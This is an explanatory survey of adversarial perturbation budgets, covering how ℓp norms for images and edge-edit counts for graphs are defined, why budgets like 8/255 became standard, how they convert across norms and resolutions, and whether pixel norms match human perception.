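# Adversarial perturbation budgets for images, point sets and graphs: how they are measured and whether they can be compared

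## What a perturbation budget is and what it stands for

An adversarial perturbation budget is the largest change to an input that a robustness test allows, according to a stated measure. Researchers set budgets to test whether a machine-learning model still gives the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input. For images, the measure is usually an ℓp norm, one of a family of measures of a vector's size, applied to the pixel change. For sets of points in space, it is a geometric distance, and for graphs (items joined by links), it is the number or share of links changed. A robustness score is meaningful only in relation to its budget, so comparing scores requires comparing their budgets first.

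The practice began with images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet recognised correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a different label of their choosing. They got the network to label a range of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after changes that people could hardly see, and they named the altered pictures adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that a single step is often enough. Their method works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the model's error, then moves every value by the same small amount ε in that direction. With ε = 0.007, this changed the answer of another image classifier, GoogLeNet, from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the labels in *Adversarial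 Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). On GoogLeNet's internal scale, 0.007 is the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store.

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, applied the idea to graphs. One of their test cases was Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 scientific papers with 7,981 links between them. The model has to predict each paper's topic from the words in its abstract and the papers it links to. Their attack, Nettack, picks one target paper at a time and adds or removes links and words. The budget was the number of links the target already had, plus two. A standard graph model classified 90% of the targets correctly before the attack and 1% afterwards.

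A budget limits the size of a change but lets the attacker choose which change to make, and much of the damage comes from that choice. When Zügner and his co-authors linked each target paper to random papers on other topics, the model still classified 61% of the targets correctly. Szegedy's group fooled a small handwritten-digit network every time with tailored changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still got half of them right.

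### The perturbation set and the scores built on it

Write x for the clean input, d for the measure of change and ε for the budget. The perturbation set contains every altered input x′ that the budget allows:

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{\,x' : d(x, x') \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

In the usual sense, an adversarial example is a member of this set for which the model f gives a wrong answer, f(x′) ≠ y. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, gives nearly this definition, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes the phenomenon as a wrong answer at a very small distance from a real example. The usual definition is weak because y is the correct label of the clean input x and may not be correct for x′. Borji therefore also gives a definition that uses an oracle g, which returns the correct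 answer for any input. Under this definition, x′ is adversarial if g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x), however far x′ lies from x.

No such oracle exists in practice. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, replace it with a reference classifier, a decision rule that they use to define the correct label of an altered graph. Most other work has neither and relies on the budget instead, on the assumption that if ε is small enough, the label of x′ is presumably still y. Definitions of adversarial examples also vary in how much they emphasize small changes. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it is close to a clean one. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, asks for similarity to the original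 and adds only that such inputs are often imperceptible.

Robust accuracy is the share of test cases that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Checking every x′ in the set would be ideal, but Gilmer's group point out that this problem is NP-hard in general for ℓp budgets, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that always works. Testers instead run an attack and count the cases still classified correctly, so the published figure is an upper bound that a better attack can only lower. In the same paper, Gilmer's group count 18 published defences that later attacks had shown to be weaker than first reported. Two scores at the same budget can therefore differ merely because one team used a stronger attack.

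The robust radius of an input is the largest budget within which the prediction cannot change. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the radius, and a certificate, which is a proof that no input in the perturbation set changes the prediction, gives a lower bound. The proof takes one line for a linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values and decides by the sign of the total, but is much longer for deep networks. If each pixel value may move by at most ε, the strongest attack on a linear classifier shifts every value by ε in the direction that pushes the total towards zero. This changes the total by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose an image has 100,000 pixel values and a total of 3, and the average absolute weight is 0.01. The absolute weights then sum to 1,000, so the robust radius is 0.003, provided the shifted values stay within the legal range. One storage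 step of an 8-bit image, 1/255 or about 0.0039, would be enough to flip the prediction. Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain why changes too small to see can have a large effect. The change in the total grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel value moves by more than ε.

A test must also say when the alteration happens. In an evasion attack the attacker alters the input of a model that has finished training, and in a poisoning attack the attacker alters the data before training. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, fit both into one formula. The attacker looks for a perturbed graph Ĝ that makes the model fail, where the model's parameters are

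$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big)$$

and G′ is the clean graph G for evasion and the perturbed graph Ĝ for poisoning. With photographs the two are easy to keep apart, because the test pictures normally play no part in training. With a citation network they run together, since the papers to classify usually sit in the same graph as the papers the model learns from, and an edit near a test paper is an edit to the training data as well. Zügner's team retrained the model after each attack for this reason, and the 1% above is a poisoning result.

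### Images, point sets and graphs as mathematical objects

An image is an array of numbers on a fixed grid. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255 that researchers often rescale to between 0 and 1. Because every value has a fixed position, we can subtract one image from another entry by entry and measure the difference.

A point set is an unordered collection of positions in space, each with three coordinates, such as the points a laser scanner records from the surface of a car. NIST groups lidar (laser ranging) with images, but entry-by-entry subtraction fails for point sets because the order in which a file lists the points carries no information. Shuffling the rows leaves the shape unchanged, yet the difference between the two files can be huge. Any distance between point sets therefore needs a rule for deciding which points to compare.

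A graph with N nodes is a pair (A, X). The adjacency matrix A has N rows and N columns, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. X holds one row of features per node, such as the words in a paper's abstract. Renumbering the nodes reorders the rows and columns but does not change the graph. Each entry of A is either 0 or 1, so the smallest possible edit to the structure is adding or removing one edge.

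Two tasks dominate the work on graphs. In node classification there is typically one large graph with labels on some of its nodes, and the model has to label the others; in graph classification there are many graphs, molecules perhaps, and each gets a single label. A graph neural network (GNN) does either by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours, layer by layer. In the graph convolutional network that Zügner and colleagues attacked, one layer computes

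$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\!\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

where H⁽⁰⁾ = X, Ã is the adjacency matrix with an added link from every node to itself, D̃ holds the number of links per node and tones down the well-connected ones, W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is a simple non-linear function that usually sets negative values to zero. After two layers a node's label depends on everything up to two links away. An edit at one paper can therefore change the model's answer for another paper that nobody touched, which cannot happen between two separate photographs once training is over.

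### Detectability, label preservation and cost

A limit on d(x, x′) is a proxy, and what it stands for differs between papers. It may mean that the change is undetectable, so neither an observer nor a statistical test can tell it was made. It may mean that the change is label-preserving, so the correct answer stays the same whether or not anyone notices the change. Or it may represent the limits of an attacker's money, skill and access.

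With photographs, it is easy to confuse whether a perturbation is detectable with whether it preserves the label. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that a small perturbation cannot change what kind of object a picture shows. This was reasonable, because people supply the labels for photographs and are unlikely to label two pictures differently if they cannot tell them apart. But people can also give the same label to pictures they can tell apart, and the 2014 paper on GoogLeNet already used one budget for undetectable changes and another for visible changes that preserve the label. For photographs, it argued that a sensible classifier should ignore differences smaller than one storage step, because a camera or file format discards them. For handwritten digits, it used ε = 0.25, about 64 storage steps, which anyone can see. The paper justified this by noting that each pixel records little more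 than ink or no ink, and that people still read the digits without trouble.

People can notice that an image has been altered and still recognize what it shows. Gilmer and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Evtimov and colleagues altered real stop signs so that a classifier would misread them. The alterations were obvious, but a driver would still have seen a stop sign. People who pirate a pay-per-view boxing match go further and crop the video or film a television screen. Their viewers notice the changes but tolerate them because they can still watch the fight.

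In graphs, the reverse can happen, and an edit that nobody notices can change the correct answer. Suppose a paper in Cora-ML has three links, all to papers on one topic. Nettack's rule allows five edits, enough to delete all three links and add two to papers on another topic. Nobody would spot five edits among 7,981 links by looking. But the paper's links are now evidence for the other topic, so if its abstract is ambiguous, a model that switches its answer has interpreted the evidence correctly. Whether the correct answer has changed depends on whether "correct" means the topic the author had in mind, which the edits don't affect, or the most likely topic given the graph. Gosch and colleagues used the second definition and tested it on synthetic graphs for which they could compute the most likely class exactly. For a majority of nodes, that class had changed in a large fraction of the graphs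 allowed by commonly used budgets.

The difficulty of making a change tracks neither of these. Gilmer's group observe that knocking over a stop sign takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, though every passer-by can see it; a subtle adversarial sign takes expertise and may fail on the real system. Jin and colleagues note that a spammer on a social network can easily create fake followers, while deleting a friendship between two strangers would require control of somebody's account. An edge count treats each of these changes as one unit. The Nettack experiments give an idea of how much access matters. With a budget of the target's number of links plus two, 1% of targets were still classified correctly when the attacker could edit the target paper directly, and 67% were when the attacker could edit only five of its neighbours.

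Software can also detect some perturbations. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) studied attacks on detectors of network intrusion and phishing, where the data obey rules. For example, of the two network protocols TCP and UDP, only TCP uses certain control flags. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples produced by leading attack methods broke such rules even though the perturbations had small norms, so a simple filter could have rejected them.

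Researchers disagree about how much detectability should matter. Gilmer's group looked for a real system whose attacker would strictly need an indistinguishable change and, as of 2018, found no compelling example. Borji adds that nobody watches the inputs to a service that checks millions of faces automatically. However, Gilmer's group also acknowledge that a less visible attack is easier to deny and may keep working for longer. The criticism seems right that tiny budgets do not describe well what attackers do. It does not affect the precision argument, which does not depend on an attacker. A classifier is flawed if its answer changes because of a difference the camera would have discarded.

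### Comparing 8/255 with 5% of edges

Suppose one paper reports robustness at ε = 8/255 for images and another at 5% of edges for a citation network. The image budget lets an attacker change every pixel value at once by up to 8 steps out of 255, or 3.1% of the range. On Cora-ML, the graph budget lets an attacker add or remove 399 edges. The 3.1% budget isn't necessarily smaller than the 5% budget, because the first percentage measures how far each pixel value can move and the second measures how many edges can change. The graph percentage also depends on the denominator. The same 399 edits affect only 0.01% of the roughly 3.9 million pairs of nodes in Cora-ML that an edge could join.

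A budget that allows changes to only a small percentage of a graph's edges can still be a severe test. Five edits around a paper with three links come to 0.06% of the edges in Cora-ML. In Zügner's experiments, budgets of this kind cut the share of correct answers for targets with one to five links from 88% to 0.3%. Ranking an image budget against a graph budget requires a quantity that can be measured for both, such as the share of observers who notice the change, the share of allowed inputs whose correct label is different, or the cost to an attacker. The ranking can depend on which quantity is used.

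## Measuring change in pixels: ℓp norms

Every image budget starts from the difference δ = x′ − x between the altered picture and the clean one, a list of d numbers with one entry for each colour value. An ℓp norm turns that list into a single size. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, the four norms in common use are

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}, \quad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \quad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \quad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

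The first is a norm only by courtesy, since halving every change leaves the count as it was.

The norms allow very different alterations. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072 values. An ℓ0 budget of 12 lets an attacker set any twelve of them to anything, which is enough to repaint four whole pixels. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps on the 0–255 scale, which typically produces a faint texture over the whole picture.

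ℓ1 and ℓ2 give the attacker a total to spend. An ℓ1 budget of 12 pays for switching twelve values from 0 to 1, or for moving all 3,072 values by one storage step each. Because ℓ2 squares the changes before adding them, large ones cost more. A budget of 0.5 covers one value moving by half the range, or four values by a quarter of the range, or all 3,072 by about 2.3 steps.

### Where the customary budgets come from

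Goodfellow's early argument for ℓ∞ was based on the precision with which images are stored. That precision limits each pixel value separately, as an ℓ∞ bound does. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, called ℓ∞ a reasonable but arbitrary choice, because it assigns the same size to a change in one corner pixel and to the same change across the entire image, while people would not judge the two to be equal.

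Storage precision justifies a budget of about 1/255 but not 8/255, because a change of eight steps survives in an ordinary image file. The larger budgets need the other justification, that the correct label stays the same. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the budgets on its public leaderboard of robust image classifiers: 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for the small pictures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. These thresholds come from earlier papers, where they were chosen so that the true label should not change anywhere in the perturbation set. This is a reason to keep ε small, but it doesn't explain why the budget should be eight steps rather than six or ten.

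Researchers probably keep using these numbers largely because they are convenient. Before the leaderboard existed, researchers commonly tested new ℓ∞ attacks on the same few published networks, and a new score is comparable with an old one only at the same budget. The early RobustBench lists even flag entries whose developers used 0.031, or 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.

The budgets were still standard in 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models give up, uses 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10, 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. *Auto-ART* (2026) takes its ten test models from the CIFAR-10 list at 8/255, where their robust accuracy ranges from 43.21% to 70.69%. There is less agreement on budgets for tests that combine several norms. *S2O* (2026), a paper on training robust networks, reports results at two sets of budgets for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, respectively: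 (2/255, 0.5, 12) and (8/255, 1.5, 12).

A shared budget makes scores comparable, but the ranking of models may hold only at that budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) plotted robust accuracy as a curve over all values of ε. Two models' curves can cross, so that one model is more accurate at small budgets and the other at large ones. Changing ε from the RobustBench value moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking and all ten ImageNet models by at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking. The researchers propose ranking defences by the whole curve, which removes the need to pick one ε, but each norm still needs its own curve.

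### Converting between norms, resolutions and scales

If every one of d values changes by ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{d\,\varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

and the ℓ1 size is εd. For ε = 8/255, about 0.0314, this gives:

| Size of the change | 32×32 colour image (d = 3,072) | 224×224 colour image (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.0314 | 0.0314 |
| ℓ2 | 1.74 | 12.2 |
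| ℓ1 | 96.4 | 4,722 |
| ℓ0 | 3,072 | 150,528 |

These are the largest ℓ2 and ℓ1 sizes that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits. The two customary CIFAR-10 budgets therefore differ greatly in size, since 8/255 in ℓ∞ allows an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about three and a half times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. In late 2020 the top entries on RobustBench's two CIFAR-10 lists came from the same paper and used the same network design, with 65.87% robust accuracy in ℓ∞ and 80.53% in ℓ2. This difference doesn't show that ℓ2 attacks are easier to resist, because the ℓ2 attacker had a much smaller budget, measured in ℓ2 length. The two sets of budgets in *S2O* are better matched. Changing every pixel value by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.43, compared with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and changing every value by 8/255 gives 1.74, compared with 1.5.

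Resolution matters most for norms that sum over pixel values, such as ℓ1 and ℓ2. Suppose we enlarge a 32×32 picture and its perturbation to 224×224 by copying each pixel into a 7×7 block. The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays the same, but its ℓ2 length becomes seven times larger and its ℓ1 size 49 times larger. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on the small picture therefore corresponds to 3.5 on the large one. A budget of 0.5 on the large picture would allow a uniform change of only a third of a storage step per value.

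Tanay and Griffin observed this scaling in linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, once at 28×28 pixels and once on the same digits enlarged to 200×200. To get 99% of the digits misclassified, they needed a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Divided by √d, these lengths are 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel, and the perturbations looked equally strong at both sizes. They used this result to reply to Goodfellow's calculation that the effect of a fixed ε on a linear classifier grows with the number of pixels. They agreed that the effect grows, but argued that enlarging an image does not by itself make a classifier more fragile, because the total that the attacker has to overturn also grows, as long as the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution.

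ℓ∞ looks safer here because it limits each value on its own, and Croce and colleagues give that as their reason for using 4/255 on ImageNet whatever the input resolution of the network. They concede that the attacker's search space is then not fully comparable from one defence to another. A network that takes in 384×384 pixels presents 2.9 times as many values to alter as one that takes in 224×224, and the greatest ℓ2 length rises from 6.1 to 10.4. The comparison between datasets can also come out backwards. ImageNet's 4/255 is half of CIFAR-10's 8/255 in ℓ∞, but at 224×224 it permits an ℓ2 length three and a half times as large.

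The meaning of a budget also depends on the scale of the pixel values. On a scale from −1 to 1, one step of an 8-bit image is 2/255, so ε = 8/255 allows a change of four steps, compared with eight on a scale from 0 to 1. The 0.007 used for the panda image is one step on GoogLeNet's internal scale but would be nearly two on a scale from 0 to 1. Many networks also standardise their input by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25, a budget of 8/255 applied after the division allows only two steps in the original image. A budget is therefore ambiguous unless it is stated with its scale, its resolution and its place in the preprocessing. Some evaluations avoid the problem by measuring every change on the 0-to-1 image and making standardisation part of the network.

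### Robustness to several norms

A network that withstands every change within one norm's budget may still fail within another's, partly because neither budget's set of perturbations contains the other. Changing one value by 127 steps is within the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 but exceeds the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, while changing every value by eight steps is within the ℓ∞ budget but exceeds the ℓ2 budget.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that robustness in one norm can rule out robustness in another. Their example is an artificial task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One feature, x₀, is large and mostly reliable. It equals y with probability p₀, which is at least one half, and −y otherwise. The other d features are only weakly informative. Each is a random number with variance 1 and mean yη, where η = α/√d for a constant α.

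Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.02. A classifier that adds up the weak features gets an average total of 200 for class +1, with a standard deviation of 100, so it is right about 98% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker who may shift each feature by 2η = 0.04 can lower the average total by 400, to −200, which makes the classifier wrong about 98% of the time. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can move the total by only 2, which hardly matters. A classifier that reads only x₀ is unaffected by shifts of 0.04, but an ℓ1 budget of 2 is just enough to turn x₀ from +1 to −1.

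Tramèr and Boneh showed that at these two budgets, every possible classifier, however it combines the features, has an error rate of at least one half when averaged over the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. A classifier that always gives the same answer achieves that rate. They acknowledge that their distribution is much simpler than real data, so the theorem shows that such a conflict can exist but not how severe it is for photographs.

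Their experiments suggest that robustness to one norm partly conflicts with robustness to another. On CIFAR-10, they trained networks on whichever attack was worse for each image, with budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 2000/255 (about 7.8) in ℓ1. Across their experiments, networks trained to resist several kinds of change usually had 5–10% additional error compared with networks that specialised in one. The results were worse on handwritten digits, where separate networks had achieved good robustness to each norm, but a single network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together reached only 52% accuracy under attacks that do not follow the network's gradient, which shows how to change an image to increase the error. Training had obscured this gradient, so gradient-based attacks overstated the network's robustness in ℓ1 and ℓ2.

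The conflict persists in newer networks. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) joined the parameter settings of a network trained against ℓ1 changes and one trained against ℓ∞ changes by a curve, so that each point on the curve is a working network. On CIFAR-100, the networks near the ℓ1 end generally resisted ℓ1 attacks best and those near the ℓ∞ end resisted ℓ∞ attacks best, while robustness to ℓ2 attacks peaked at two places in between. Because no single setting was best against all three, they built a network that chooses among differently specialised layers for each input.

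This raised union accuracy, the share of images that survive the attacks in all three norms, by 2.37 percentage points over the strongest earlier method on CIFAR-100 and by 2.13 points on a 100-class version of ImageNet. These gains are modest for a design that no longer uses one set of parameters for all three norms. Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest single-norm score, so a good ℓ∞ score does not guarantee good union accuracy.

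### How concentrated an ℓ1 attack needs to be

Even within one norm, the same budget allows very different perturbations. With an ℓ1 budget of 4 on a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker can switch four values from 0 to 1, or move all 3,072 values by about a third of the step between adjacent 8-bit levels. The ℓ2 norms of these perturbations are 2 and about 0.07. ℓ1 attacks tend to make a few large changes, and *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested whether their success depends on that concentration.

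They kept the ℓ1 budget B and added a cap c on the change to any single value, so that the attacker had to satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_1 \le B, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le c, \qquad x + \delta \in [0,1]^d$$

They lowered the cap from 1, which is no restriction, to 64/255, then halved it repeatedly down to 2/255. At each cap they reran three established ℓ1 attacks, including the one Tramèr and Boneh designed, on six ordinary networks. They measured attack success, the share of correctly classified images whose label the attack changes. For each of the 18 pairings of attack and network, they recorded the smallest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success.

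Those caps lay between 8/255 and 32/255 on CIFAR-10 with B = 4, and between 4/255 and 16/255 on ImageNet with B = 20. Over all 18 pairings, the typical attack kept 97% of its success while its largest single change fell by 80%. For one attack on an ImageNet network, a cap of 4/255 lowered success only from 89% to 85%. With B = 20, an attacker who uses the full budget under that cap must change at least 1,275 values, compared with at least 20 without it. The capped attack also stays within the customary ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet, so the same change can count as both an ℓ1 attack and a small ℓ∞ attack.

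A capped attack might look more spread out only because it uses less of its budget. To check, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attacks with the same total change that the capped ones had used on each image. On the ImageNet network, the median largest change was 117 steps without the cap and 4 steps with it. However, the attack has to search under the cap from the start. When they trimmed the largest changes in finished uncapped perturbations for CIFAR-10 to 16/255, one attack's success rate was 3.8%, compared with about 92% when it had searched under the cap.

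The caps depend on the attack as much as on the network. Every perturbation that a cap allows is also allowed without it, so a perfect attack could never do better under a cap. Yet one attack on an ImageNet network succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. The uncapped search evidently missed perturbations available to it, and a poor uncapped search makes "95% of uncapped success" easier to reach. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% also raises the median cap from 8/255 to 32/255.

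Concentrating the change in a few values mattered more for networks with adversarial training, which learn from attacked images. Against two networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, one on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, the strongest ℓ1 attack lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tested. This fits Tramèr and Boneh's view that a defence against small changes everywhere can leave a network vulnerable to large changes to a few values. A second attack on the same ImageNet network kept all its success at 4/255, but this is weak counterevidence because the attack had succeeded on only 6% of images without a cap.

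A single ℓ1 number does not determine whether an attacker makes a few drastic changes or thousands of slight ones, and networks differ in which they can withstand. Adding a cap partly resolves this, but it does not determine where in the image the changes fall, because all four norms ignore position. For example, 64 values that each change by 16/255 have the same ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes whether they form one solid patch or are scattered across the image.

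## Do pixel norms track what people see?

A pixel norm can stand in for visual similarity only if a small norm is both necessary and sufficient for two images to look alike. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, put the claim in this form:

$$\text{necessary: } x' \text{ looks like } x \;\Rightarrow\; \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon \qquad\quad \text{sufficient: } \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; x' \text{ looks like } x$$

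If two images can look alike even when the norm of their difference is large, some lookalikes lie outside the budget, and a test within the budget misses them. If a small norm doesn't guarantee that two images look alike, the budget includes pictures that no longer look like the original. The test may then count a network's answer as wrong when people would give the same one, and a network trained on such pictures learns wrong labels.

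Saying that a perturbed image "looks like" the original can mean either that people can't see the change or that they would still give the image the same label. Some of the studies below measured what people notice, and others measured which label they choose.

### A slight rotation

Two pictures can look alike even when the norm of the difference between them is large. Sharif and colleagues showed this with two examples from Engstrom and colleagues, who had shifted and rotated 32×32 photographs by small amounts. A network labelled the moved dog a cat and the moved horse a truck, although both pictures look much as they did before. In each case at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 distance was at least 15.83, more than 30 times the customary CIFAR-10 budget, and the largest single change was at least 0.87, nearly 28 times the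 customary ℓ∞ budget.

The distances are so large because subtraction compares values at the same grid position. In a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, a shift of one pixel turns every black value white and every white value black. This produces the greatest possible distance in all four norms, yet the pattern looks the same. Photographs contain fewer sharp edges, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale wherever a dark animal meets a bright background.

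Defences built for ℓp changes fail against rotations and shifts, as Engstrom's group found. A high score at 8/255 therefore shows robustness to small pixel changes, but not to a slightly different camera angle. A tester can add rotations and shifts to the perturbation set, but each needs its own limit, in degrees or pixels.

### Different digits that lie close together

Goodfellow (2018), in the annotated lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, demonstrated that a small norm isn't sufficient either. He searched MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28×28 grey pixels, for the closest pair of different digits in each norm, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. For comparison, he added random noise of up to 0.3 to every pixel of a 4, and the 4 stays readable.

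| Pair of images | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7, closest in ℓ0 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| 7 and 9, closest in ℓ1 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| 4 and 9, closest in ℓ2 | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| 4 and 9, closest in ℓ∞ | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| 4 and its noisy copy | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

Measured in ℓ0, ℓ1 or ℓ2, the noisy copy is farther from its original than some digits are from a different digit. An ℓ2 budget of 4.8 is just large enough to allow the noise, but it is more than enough to turn one of these 4s into a 9. ℓ∞ is the only one of the four norms in which the noisy copy is closer to its original than any two different digits are to each other. Goodfellow's explanation is that an ℓ∞ bound keeps an attacker from concentrating the whole change on a few pixels, which is how one erases or draws a stroke.

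The distances also limit how large a budget can sensibly be. The pixel-by-pixel average of the 4 and the 9 that are closest in ℓ2 lies 1.415 from each. At any larger ℓ2 budget, a perfect score would require the network to classify this same image as both a 4 and a 9. In ℓ∞ the conflict starts at 0.38, above the 0.25 that Goodfellow's 2014 paper used for digits. These are only upper limits, because a careful edit may change what the image shows well before the halfway point.

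Goodfellow was mainly arguing against ℓ2 and did not present the table as a general ranking of norms. He noted that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can do better on other examples. He also called it a common misconception that perturbations should be small in order to be imperceptible. In his view, the norm is an easy way to extend a known label to nearby unlabelled images, so ε should be as large as it can be without changing the class. On this view, people may notice the change as long as they would still give the image the same label.

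### Asking people what an altered picture shows

Sharif and colleagues tested sufficiency with 399 people in the United States. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 small images. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool a network but not people, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount but in a way meant to fool people as well. The team compared the groups' labels rather than asking how similar two images were, because people may take "similar" in different ways.

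| Norm and images | Size of change | Correct labels, unaltered | Correct labels, altered to fool the network | Correct labels, altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, MNIST digits | 4.9% and 4.5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor, watching the network's answer while trying to change as few pixels as possible. The 4.5% is about 35 of the 784 pixels, slightly fewer than the automatic attack changed. The edits had in effect drawn a different digit, and participants were confident in their wrong answers, with an average rating of 4.19 out of 5.

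For the photographs, an algorithm changed the images while keeping the norm fixed, guided by SSIM, a measure of structural similarity explained below. It was set to produce high similarity in the images meant to fool only the network and low similarity in the others. Participants' confidence fell to about 3 out of 5 for the low-similarity images, so many of these images had probably become hard to recognise rather than convincing as pictures of something else.

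The digit result is the stronger evidence, because the amount of change matches that of a published attack. The budgets for the photographs were much larger than those now in use. An ℓ2 distance of 6 is twelve times the customary 0.5, and 0.1 in ℓ∞ is about 25 storage steps, three times the customary eight. Sharif and colleagues found no published limit for an imperceptible ℓ2 change, so they picked 6 by trial. They accept that a lower threshold might be enough, but note that attacks might then fail to fool the network. Their results do not imply that published adversarial examples look wrong to people, because an attack may happen to produce harmless-looking changes even though its budget allows misleading ones.

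### When a change becomes noticeable

People can notice a change to an image long before it makes them misidentify what the image shows. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) therefore measured the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that an observer detects. The researchers altered photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299×299 pixels, in ten ways. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change step by step, could return to the original at any time, and submitted the picture when it first looked different. In four further trials, the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20. The researchers excluded anyone who missed that point by more than two steps, which left 42 of 68 participants.

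The experiment could test every ℓp norm at once. Eight of the ten alterations moved a chosen set of s colour values by the same amount a, each towards the middle of the range. Such a change has the size

$$\|x'-x\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{s} a^p\Big)^{1/p} = a\,s^{1/p}$$

Two alterations with the same s and a therefore have the same norm for every p. If any of these norms matched perception, people would start to notice both alterations at the same a.

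Pixel norms did not track what people noticed in experiments by Sen and colleagues. They changed 288 red values in the cat picture, either at random positions or around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered change at 62 steps on the 0–255 scale and the change around the eyes at 37. In the panda picture, a change to 288 red values in 288 pixels became noticeable at a median of 57.5 steps, but a change to the same number of values became noticeable at 31 when they made up all three colours of 96 pixels. People evidently respond to where a change falls and whether it alters all three colours of a pixel, and no ℓp norm measures either.

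In one case a larger change was harder to see. Changes to a central square of the panda picture became noticeable at a median of 6 steps, compared with 9.5 for changes to every pixel. At equal strength, the change to the whole picture is larger under every norm with a finite p above zero. The team guesses that the square's border stood out against the black-and-white animal.

Adversarial patterns were easier to see than an even reduction in contrast. On the macaw picture, participants typically noticed a pattern from a standard iterative attack at an ℓ2 length of about 1,049 on the 0–255 scale. They typically noticed a reduction in contrast, which moved every value towards mid-grey, at about 4,402. Spread evenly over the picture's 268,203 values, these lengths equal about 2 and 8.5 steps per value. A budget of eight steps per value can therefore allow one change that most people would see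 and another that about half would miss.

Of the measures tested, the ℓ3 norm best approximated what participants could see, because it varied least across the changes they found just noticeable. It still varied considerably, and the test covered only three photographs and ten kinds of change, which is hardly enough to justify adopting ℓ3 as a standard. The thresholds are also probably lower than they would be in practice, because someone checking incoming pictures may have no original to compare them with.

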